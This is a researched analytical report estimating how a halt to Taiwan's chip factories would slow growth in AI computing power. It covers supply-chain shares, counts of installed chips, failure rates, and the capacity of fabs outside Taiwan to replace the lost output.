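# How Losing Taiwan's Chip Factories Would Affect AI Compute and AI Progress

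## What Taiwan's chip factories make and what counts as losing them

Taiwan, an island off the coast of China, makes nearly all of the processors that run advanced artificial intelligence. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. TSMC is a foundry, which means it makes chips to its customers' designs, in factories called fabs. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the island also lies in an earthquake zone. If the fabs stopped, AI companies would lose their main source of new computing power, and AI would presumably advance more slowly. Published figures for the delay range from 20 months to 15 years. They differ partly because people disagree about AI, and probably also because people mean different things by losing the fabs.

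An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists of huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Companies use them mainly for training, which produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers against huge amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users or do work. Developers also use a good deal of computing power ("compute") to test research ideas. Researchers also keep finding methods that get a more capable model out of the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. This doesn't directly require new fabs, so losing chips would not reduce AI progress by the same proportion.

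One AI chip may do many times the work of another, so analysts measure totals in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI.

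### From design to server

The first step in making a chip is designing it. The five largest designers in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which are American, and Huawei, which is Chinese. Taiwan's share of this step is therefore close to zero, and the designs would survive the loss of the island. But they would be hard to move to another foundry, because a design has to fit a particular foundry's manufacturing process. Getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, as the technology newsletter Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out.

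The next step is fabrication. A fab builds up circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, using machines that print patterns with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each wafer yields multiple processors, called dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan.

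Two lower figures also circulate, but neither is specific to AI chips. TSMC took 72.5 percent of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that total includes older and simpler chips. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips at 62 percent in 2024. That figure measures capacity by location and covers all advanced processors, including those for phones and PCs. For AI chips, 90 percent is the better guide and may be a little low. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

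A die can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so designers surround it with stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI found that HBM had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. Taiwan matters much less for HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung at 50 and 33 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron at 18 percent. Micron fabricates memory in Japan and carries out later steps in Taiwan, according to Fortune (2025), so Taiwan handles at most about 18 percent of the world's HBM. Micron expects a plant in Singapore to start contributing in 2027, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

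Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory into one working AI chip. TSMC's main process for this is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The New York Times put TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 95 percent in June 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026). That figure may already be out of date. TrendForce expects TSMC to reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and outside packaging firms to add 50,000 to 60,000, which would leave TSMC with about 70 percent of capacity. But several big packaging firms, including Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries, are also Taiwanese, so losing the island would probably remove much more capacity than TSMC's share.

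AI companies already buy nearly all of the world's advanced packaging, so they could not make up for a loss of it by outbidding other buyers. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced dies. If the world lost some dies and nothing else, AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for the rest. But there are fewer dies left to bid for as AI companies use more of them, and the research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI chips could take 86 percent of the capacity of TSMC's 3-nanometer process by 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

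The last step is server assembly, in which manufacturers mount the chips on boards and add power, cooling and networking. According to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, Taiwan supplied 36 percent of American server imports by value in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent, but Mexico led in the second quarter. Some reports, including Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*, claim that Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's AI servers. That figure seems to include servers that Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build in other countries.

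Mexican server assembly depends on Taiwan more than its share suggests. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026) reports that Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026 but also imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the same period. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan for parts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Many of those parts are surely easier to replace than a 3-nanometer die, but a server can't ship if even one connector is missing.

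Epoch AI estimates that die fabrication happens roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. If only the fabs stopped, dies already in the pipeline could keep shipments going for about four months. If everything on the island stopped at once, those dies would be stuck there too. Fabs that restarted with empty production lines would yield no finished AI chips for at least another four months.

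### Installed base and new supply

The installed base is all the AI chips working at a given time. The largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, and since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States. A halt in Taiwan would stop new supply, which is the chips manufacturers add in each period. The installed base would keep running, so chatbots would keep answering and training runs would continue on existing hardware.

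That may sound mild, and for a week or a month it would be. But the industry has come to depend on growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means a doubling every nine months. Suppose that rate had always held, and write *S* for the compute sold in the latest year. The year before brought 0.4*S*, the year before that 0.16*S*, and so on, so everything ever sold adds up to

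*S* × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = *S* / 0.6.

If total AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of the total. The no-halt path is the growth that would have occurred had Taiwanese output continued. If all new supply stopped for a year, the total would stay the same and end the year at 40 percent of the no-halt path. After two years without new supply, it would be at 16 percent.

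This illustration ignores chips that wear out, treats all supply as Taiwanese, and assumes that 2.5-fold growth would have continued. But it shows how AI companies could keep every chip they own and still fall far behind where they expected to be.

### Ways of losing the fabs

The loss most people imagine is the destruction of the fabs. Bombs or missiles might hit them by accident, since Taiwan is dense and many military targets sit near its industrial areas. An attacker might also hit them on purpose. *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) recounts an article in a U.S. Army journal that argued for bombing TSMC's plants to keep them out of Chinese hands.

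A blockade could stop chips from leaving Taiwan and imported materials from reaching the fabs, without damaging the fabs themselves. Power failures, severed undersea cables or engineers unwilling to work under siege would have much the same effect. Recovery could be fairly quick if the fabs stayed intact, though Bloomberg Economics expects that idled fabs might need months to resume exports.

The fabs might also survive under Chinese control, but it is doubtful that they would produce much. According to press reports from 2024, ASML builds a remote kill switch into its EUV machines, and the Dutch government has simulated an invasion to assess the risks. The United States might also extend its export controls to the island. For AI in the rest of the world, Chinese control would be almost the same as losing the fabs, but if they could be kept running, they would matter a great deal to the balance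 between the United States and China.

An estimate must also specify how much of the supply chain is lost. Any likely event that stopped Taiwan's fabs would also stop the packaging lines a few miles away, although "losing TSMC" often refers to fabrication alone. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told reporters in June 2026 that AI needs logic chips, memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power together (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The sensible default is to assume that Taiwan's packaging, server assembly and parts production stop along with the fabs.

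TSMC's plants abroad are harder to classify. Its first fab in Arizona makes chips on a 4-nanometer process; the second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026 and plans twelve on the site, at least two of them for packaging (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

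For now, dies from Arizona that need CoWoS are flown back to Taiwan. TSMC aims to have CoWoS in Arizona by 2029, and in June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). If Taiwan were lost before those lines open, the Arizona fab could still make good dies, but very few places could package them. The fab might also run short of Taiwanese materials and spare parts, and of help from engineers at headquarters. An estimate that adds all of Arizona's wafers to the surviving supply is therefore too high for the next two years or so, and perhaps about right for 2030.

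### Three reference cases

Three cases cover most of this range. Each starts from the industry as it stood in December 2026, and in each one nobody, including China, receives Taiwan's output during the halt.

| Case | In Taiwan | TSMC's fabs abroad | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month interruption | Fabs survive, but no chips, packaging, servers or parts leave the island | Arizona makes dies and can package few of them | Taiwan returns to full output after six months |
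| Three-year halt | Fabs and packaging lines stop because of damage, dead machines or missing staff | Fabs run, after early shortages of Taiwanese inputs; packaging abroad grows slowly | Repairs in Taiwan and new plants elsewhere make up the lost output after three years |
| Permanent loss | Taiwan never supplies the world again | Fabs abroad become the core of a new industry | Output climbs back over many years, with no clear end date |

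The six months in the first case run from the last shipment of AI chips to the next one. An empty pipeline takes about 16 weeks to refill, so a blockade that idled the fabs for only ten weeks could cause a gap that long. The second case lasts roughly as long as it takes to build a single new fab, which Wei puts at two to three years. That is somewhat optimistic if the fabs are destroyed, since the world would then need many new fabs at once, and somewhat pessimistic if they only lost power and staff. The third case differs from the second in more than length, because supply returns gradually and the result depends mostly on how fast it grows.

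None of the three is a forecast. A six-month interruption looks the most plausible result of a blockade, because Bloomberg Economics thinks a blockade would be broken or called off well within a year.

### What a war would add

A war over Taiwan would disrupt much more than the chip supply. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a conflict between the United States and China would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of global GDP. That loss would be larger than those from the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic. China would lose 11 percent of its GDP, the United States 6.6 percent, and South Korea, which makes most of the HBM, 23 percent. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade without a war would cost 5.3 percent of global GDP.

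These numbers rest on assumptions that a reader should know. The war lasts a year, which the authors chose for simplicity and comparability; they find a few months plausible. It stays within the Asia-Pacific region, with no nuclear weapons and no strikes on the American or Chinese homeland. Damage then spreads through three channels:

- **Chips.** The world loses Taiwan's 62 percent of cutting-edge logic capacity and 31 percent of less advanced capacity, and China stops exporting its own chips. Industries that use chips shrink in step with the supply. With the knock-on shortages, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent.
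- **Trade and shipping.** Trade between the United States and China drops to zero, American allies and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other, and ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose capacity.
- **Finance.** Market volatility jumps by five standard deviations, about as much as after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The result depends most on the assumption about chips, which could overstate or understate the loss. Companies with stockpiles would suffer less at first, but if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the global loss would exceed 15 percent. The model also leaves out China's hold on critical minerals and magnets, and according to the paper, a crash in AI shares could be worse than the financial shock in the model.

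A chip-only estimate sets all of this aside, for decent reasons. An earthquake could stop the fabs without any war. The wider effects of a war would also work in opposite directions. A financial crash would cut spending on data centers, leaving fewer buyers for the remaining chips, while closed ports would worsen the shortage by keeping Korean memory from whoever could still package it. A government at war might spend heavily on AI or might take the chips for something else. Nobody has a good way to convert a fall in GDP into H100-equivalents, and including a guess would obscure the part of the estimate that can be calculated. But a chip-only figure probably understates the delay from an actual war, because a war would also hurt South Korea and Japan, and any replacement for Taiwan would depend heavily on them.

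We first count the chips already installed and whatever new supply survives, then estimate how soon other factories could replace the rest, using past hardware shortages as a check. Next, we estimate who would get the scarce chips and how their owners would split them between training and inference. We then convert the slower growth of compute into slower AI progress, allowing for better algorithms and for a rebound when supply returns. This gives the total delay, meaning how much later a given level of AI arrives than it would without the halt. Finally, we compare the result for the United States with that for China.

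## Counting the AI chips that would remain

If Taiwan's output stopped in December 2026, the world would still have AI chips equivalent to roughly 53 million H100s, about a fifth of them not yet running. Because nobody counts these chips directly, the figure comes from estimates of how many chips each designer has sold. The most complete public set of these estimates is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, last updated on November 24, 2026.

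### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. It rarely discloses how many chips it ships, but it reports revenue every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), from Epoch AI, estimates the number of chips from the part of that revenue that comes from AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models, using Nvidia executives' statements on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. An H100 has sold for about $25,000 to $30,000, so $10 billion of H100 revenue means 330,000 to 400,000 chips.

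The researchers then convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip type can perform per second at its peak. Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, counts as 2.5 H100s, and the older A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

For Google's TPUs, which Google buys through Broadcom, the researchers estimate what Google paid Broadcom (about $12 billion in 2025) and divide it by an estimated price per chip, calculated as the cost of parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

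Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The overestimate for Hopper partly offsets the underestimate for Blackwell, and the total in H100-equivalents is about 7 percent too low.

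The totals below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026. Those estimates only partly cover the last quarter of 2025, so for that quarter the table uses the 4.5 million H100-equivalents given in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Year | Sold during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Sold since 2022 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
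| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 21 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, and the rest of this section uses that figure. Part of the difference from the January estimates comes from Amazon. Those estimates assumed that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but the company later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. Because a Trainium2 is worth only two-thirds of an H100, the correction lowers the world total by less than 4 percent. An older figure of "more than 15 million", from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, probably predates most of the sales data for late 2025.

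The total of 20 million is probably right to within 20 percent or so, given the check against Huang's numbers. Epoch AI gives most of its estimates a 90 percent interval of about 1.5-fold in either direction, but the total could be as low as 13 million or as high as 30 million only if every estimate erred the same way. The intervals for Nvidia's chips are also much narrower, often within 20 percent of the median.

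This error matters less than it seems for estimating the delay, which depends on the ratio of surviving chips to the chips there would have been without a halt. Both counts start from the same total, so the ratio is the same whether that total is 16 million or 24 million, as long as the growth rate doesn't change.

The database starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and it omits smaller designers, gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. These gaps make its total too low, while including chips that have since broken or been scrapped makes it too high. Both effects should be small, since most of the world's AI computing power is less than two years old.

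H100-equivalents also have a less obvious weakness as a unit. They measure peak 8-bit operations, which reveal little about memory or the links between chips, and both matter a great deal for running large models. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A halt in chip production would therefore reduce growth in inference capacity by more than a count in H100-equivalents would show.

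### Chips still in boxes

These totals count chips once they reach a buyer, which may be a server manufacturer. It may then take months to build the chips into servers, ship the servers to a data center and connect them to power and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes this takes between 1.5 and 6 months, with a median of about 3 months.

The evidence for that range is thin. The best comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to "within weeks" by late that year. The lag can also increase sharply for many buyers at once. In early 2025, many companies that had received Nvidia's GB200 systems reportedly could not use them for months because the racks overheated.

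A lag of three months would hardly matter if sales were steady. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the newest chips make up so much of the total that a short lag leaves a large share of it idle. If every chip takes *L* quarters to install, the share of all chips that are running is

2.5^(−*L*/4),

which comes to 89 percent for half a quarter, 80 percent for one quarter and 63 percent for two. Epoch AI gets a similar result from the sales data: of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. A single average lag is a simplification, since some chips go into service at once and others sit in storage for much longer.

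Chips already sold but not yet installed would soften the initial effect of a halt. At recent growth rates, designers will sell about 11 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 42 million H100-equivalents will be running at the end of the year, and another 11 million will be awaiting installation. If the fabs stopped then, the world's working AI compute could still grow by up to about 25% over the next three months or so.

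Some of that cushion would be stuck in Taiwan. If half of the 11 million were still with server manufacturers, and a third of those were in Taiwan, in line with Taiwan's share of American server imports, that would be about 2 million H100-equivalents. Others would be in Mexico or Texas, in servers that still needed a Taiwanese part. This split is a guess, but it suggests that most of the cushion would survive.

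Chip designers also hold a second, smaller reserve of chips they have made but not yet sold. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished products. Companies record inventory at production cost, so these sums represent more chips than they would at market prices. About three-quarters of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI chips and a B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, so the finished products might have included a million AI chips, or some 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The true figure was probably closer to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 of the weaker H200s in stock, apparently meant for China.

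If this inventory has grown in line with sales, it would come to about 5 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. It would add to the 53 million, whereas the chips waiting for installation are already in that total. How much of the inventory would be usable depends on where Nvidia stores it. Another $8.8 billion was work in progress, presumably nearly all of it in Taiwan, on the packaging lines or waiting for them.

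### The growth that would stop

The 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024 is slower than in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for the new H100 and the computing power sold each quarter grew about 6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures. An earlier, often-repeated estimate of 3.3-fold a year included the 2023 surge, so it is too high for projecting future growth.

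Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. Growth of 2.5-fold brings sales to 33.3 million in 2026 and the total at the end of that year to 53.3 million. Multiplying 20 million by the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI reported in November gives a similar total of 52 million. TPU shipments also grew 2.5-fold, from about 0.8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 to 2 million a year later.

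Carrying on in this way gives the no-halt path. If *A* is the amount sold in the last year before the halt and *g* is the yearly growth of sales, the total after *n* years without a halt is

53.3 + *A* × (*g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ).

With *A* at 33.3 million and *g* at 2.5, the total without a halt would reach 137 million after one year, 345 million after two and 866 million after three. The surviving chips would be 39 percent of that total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

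Taiwan's share of production applies only to new supply, so losing its factories would not mean losing 90 percent of the world's AI compute. Such percentages are often misread as a loss of existing chips.

The 866 million figure is open to doubt because of the spending it would require. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, while each dollar buys roughly 30 percent more computing power each year. Together, these increase the computing power bought each year about 2.2-fold. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Three more years of 70 percent growth would take it to nearly $5 trillion. That might happen if AI earns enormous revenue, but it seems unlikely.

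So the growth rate deserves more attention than the starting total. The next table shows the ratio of the chip stock without a halt to the frozen stock under different assumptions. In the first row, spending stays flat from 2026 on, and the amount of compute sold each year grows only because chips deliver more compute per dollar.

| Yearly growth of sales | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
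|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (flat spending) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 2-fold | 2.3 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| 2.5-fold (recent trend) | 2.6 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 3-fold | 2.9 | 8.5 | 25 |

The choice of row makes a modest difference for a one-year halt but changes the answer sixfold for a three-year halt. Even with flat spending, the world without the halt would have had four times as much AI compute as the frozen stock.

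### Failure, depreciation and obsolescence

The frozen stock would also shrink as chips wear out. Published estimates of how long an AI chip lasts vary a lot, partly because some measure the time until the chip breaks, others the time until its owner finishes writing off its cost, and others the time until it becomes a poor choice next to newer chips, even if it still works.

Physical failure is the only one of these that destroys computing power, and operators publish little about it. The best-known public record is Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, which the company trained on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 percent of the number of chips, or about 9 percent a year at that rate.

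That rate is probably too high as an estimate of permanent losses. Technicians can get some interrupted chips back into service with a reset or a minor repair, and one bad chip can fail more than once. New hardware also tends to fail more in its first months, until the defective units are gone. But old hardware eventually starts failing more often too, and newer chips run at higher power (1,200 watts for a B200, compared with 700 for an H100). Blackwell chips are too new for anyone to have observed how millions of them hold up with age.

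Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads the cost of a purchase in its books. It reflects a judgment about economic value and doesn't determine how long a chip will work. Companies with much the same hardware choose different periods. In their accounts for 2025, Alphabet used six years for its servers, Microsoft up to six and Meta five and a half. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its figure from five years, while Amazon shortened its figure for some servers from six years to five.

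Treating accounting life as physical life can lead to large errors. If every chip failed at exactly six years old, the world would lose only the chips from 2022 and 2023 by December 2029, which make up 3 percent of the stock. Nearly seven-eighths of the 53 million would date from 2025 or 2026. Someone who misread a six-year accounting life might instead remove a sixth of the original stock every year, which would halve it in three years.

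If chips lasted only four years, the world would lose everything from before 2026, or 38 percent of the stock, within three years of the halt. If they lasted only three, it would lose the entire stock in that time. You et al. put the typical lifespan at three to six years, so both cases are conceivable. But that range describes how long owners have used chips while better ones kept arriving, and Epoch AI thinks many chips from 2023 or earlier are still in service.

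Obsolescence accounts for much of the rest. Epoch AI found that developers trained the last frontier model on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. Developers moved on because newer chips did more work per dollar and per watt. If production halted, they would have no newer chips to move to, so existing chips would largely stop becoming obsolete.

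### Why owners would keep old chips running

Once a company has paid for a chip, it makes sense to run it for as long as its work is worth more than the electricity and upkeep. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, which costs roughly $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. In August 2025 an H100 rented for about $1.30 an hour on a long contract, or $11,400 a year if it never sat idle, which is about 11 times its electricity cost. Even an A100, from 2020, would have earned around five times its electricity cost at the same price per unit of computing.

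Those prices are from a time when supply was growing rapidly. When supply tightened in the first months of 2026, the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent, according to Epoch AI. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center and part of its successor. Most of the chips in Colossus 1 are Hoppers, a design from 2022. A halt in Taiwan's chip production would presumably push prices much higher still, making almost every working chip worth running.

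Owners also retire old chips to free up space and power for new ones. During a halt, they would have half-finished data centers and no new chips to put in them, so the spare power and cooling would make it easier to keep old machines running. They could also run chips a little slower and cooler to make them last longer, though it's not clear that they would when computing power is so valuable.

Repairs would be harder. Suppliers normally replace faulty chips, but after a halt they could do so only until stocks ran out. A workshop couldn't simply swap a failed memory stack for a good one, because advanced packaging bonds the memory and the processor into a single unit. Memory faults like the 72 at Meta might therefore make a whole chip unusable.

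Much of what breaks in a data center is ordinary equipment such as power supplies, fans, pumps, cables and network cards. Taiwanese companies make many of these parts, but factories elsewhere could learn to make most of them far sooner than they could make a 3-nanometer die. Until then, a missing pump could idle a rack of 72 working chips. Operators would probably strip dead servers for parts, which works well when they have many nearly identical machines. It may work less well for Nvidia's GB200 systems, which join two GPUs and a CPU, so one bad GPU can take a good one out of service.

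### The frozen stock over three years

Permanent losses could plausibly run from 2 to 15 percent of chips a year. The low rate assumes that technicians fix most faults and that spare parts last. The middle rate, 5 percent, is about what Meta's figures would imply if a little over half of the GPU and memory faults were fatal. The high rate assumes that nearly all of those faults are fatal, and that aging and missing parts disable many more chips. All three rates are judgments, and the high one is meant to be pessimistic.

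The table starts from 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and assumes no new supply at all.

| Time since the halt | 2% lost a year | 5% lost a year | 15% lost a year | No-halt path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 1 year | 52 | 51 | 45 | 137 |
| 2 years | 51 | 48 | 39 | 345 |
| 3 years | 50 | 46 | 33 | 866 |

The assumption of no new supply is slightly too pessimistic, because Huawei's separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for about 3 percent of the computing power sold in late 2025, would presumably keep running. The no-halt column leaves out wear, but this would make little difference because most of the chips in that stock would be new. The table also counts chips as soon as they are sold. If it counted only running chips, the stock would start at around 42 million, rise for a few months as operators installed the cushion, and then decline.

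Wear matters much less than the lost growth. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the high case, which loses almost 40 percent of the chips in three years, is equal to losing about six months of growth. The middle case, with a loss of 14 percent, is equal to about two months, and the low case to three or four weeks. The halt itself removes three years of growth, so an estimate that ignored wear entirely would be off by about a sixth at worst, which is less than the error from a wrong growth rate.

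Chip failures would matter little in a six-month interruption. Without a halt, the stock would grow to about 86 million H100-equivalents in that time. The frozen stock would be 62 percent of that, and even the high failure rate would lower that share by only a few percentage points. Failures would matter much more if the factories were lost permanently. After ten years, 82 percent of the original chips would still work at the low rate, 60 percent at the middle rate and 20 percent at the high rate, though the failure rate would probably not stay constant for that long. By then, however, the number of working chips would depend mostly on what other factories had built.

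## Estimating how soon other factories could replace the output

Factories outside Taiwan could probably restore AI chip production to between a quarter and two-thirds of its 2026 level in the third year of a halt, up from less than a tenth in the first. Packaging would limit them most, because the rest of the world has enough advanced fabs to make a fair number of AI dies but few plants that can package them into working chips.

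How soon other factories could replace the output depends partly on how many wafers AI chips use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts world production of 3- and 5-nanometer wafers at about 3.8 million in 2025. (These names refer to generations of manufacturing process, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC's 4-nanometer process is a variant of its 5-nanometer one.) The four largest American designers used about 11 percent of those wafers for AI chips, or 35,000 a month. The computing power they sold then grew 2.5-fold in 2026. If newer designs got a quarter more computing power out of each wafer, AI chips used roughly 70,000 wafers a month in 2026, though that figure could easily be off by 20,000 either way.

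### TSMC's fabs abroad

Fabs that already make the right dies would replace the output fastest. Of the five fabs TSMC lists outside Taiwan, only the one in Arizona is advanced enough for current AI chips. It uses the 4-nanometer process that Nvidia's B200 and B300 are made on, so those chips would need little or no redesign. The City of Phoenix says the fab's yield, the share of dies that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

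Its capacity is harder to determine. TSMC mentions only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the Arizona campus. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable*, a weak source, gives about 10,000 a month at first, rising toward 30,000. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). As a rough check, if those chips average one square centimeter, they take about 14,000 wafers a month. The fab also has other customers, so a total of 20,000 to 30,000 seems plausible.

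At 30,000 wafers a month, this fab could supply about 40 percent of the dies that AI chips used in 2026, but only if TSMC gave all of its output to AI companies. Customers had reportedly reserved the full output of four Arizona fabs by March 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). Apple would have to give up its share, either voluntarily or under compulsion.

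TSMC's next fab in Arizona will use the 3-nanometer process. Builders finished the structure in 2025, and the company now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, an account of its October 2026 earnings call. The two years in between are spent mostly on installing equipment and getting it to work. Technicians first have to stabilize the temperature, pressure and humidity of the empty building. According to 3DTested, they can then install many of the tools in hours or days each, but lithography machines take much longer, and getting the first group of tools to work together takes months. Customers then have to qualify their own designs by proving that chips from the new line work reliably. Output in 2027 would be small even if everything went well.

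The next fabs are a 3-nanometer fab in Japan, which TSMC (2026) plans to start in 2028, and a third fab in Arizona, due by the end of the decade. The City of Phoenix also says that Arizona will have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond once all the announced fabs are complete. That figure is of little use for estimating what Arizona could produce in 2027 or 2028.

### Samsung and Intel

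Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's competitors together have about 10 percent (range 5 to 15 percent) of the world's capacity at 5 nanometers and below. In late 2025 that was about 36,000 wafers a month (range 17,000 to 57,000). Samsung presumably has most of it, though it is unclear how much of Intel's capacity the estimate includes.

Samsung also has a 2-nanometer fab in Texas, which Elon Musk said in July 2025 would be dedicated to Tesla's AI6 chip, according to TrendForce. Wang reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has called Samsung's hope of catching up within ten years a "pipe dream", but Wei is not neutral, since TSMC competes with Samsung.

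Intel's newest production process, 18A, runs mainly at a fab in Arizona. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts that fab's maximum output at about 40,000 wafers a month, compared with perhaps 90,000 for TSMC's 2-nanometer process at the end of 2026. Intel needs much of that capacity for its own processors, and a halt would also leave it short of the chips it buys from TSMC. AI data centers need ordinary processors too, so converting the whole fab to AI chips might not be desirable.

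Neither Samsung nor Intel publishes its yields, and yield matters more for AI chips than for most others because the dies are so large. In a simple model where defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of working dies is

e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the die. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90 percent of one-square-centimeter phone chips would work, but only 45 percent of dies the size of an H100, which measures about eight. At 0.3 defects, the phone chip would still yield 74 percent and the AI die only 9 percent. Designers soften this by adding spare cores and switching off faulty ones. Still, a process that is good enough for phones can be nearly useless for AI, and a figure such as the 92 percent that Silicon Wire reports for Arizona means little without the size of the die.

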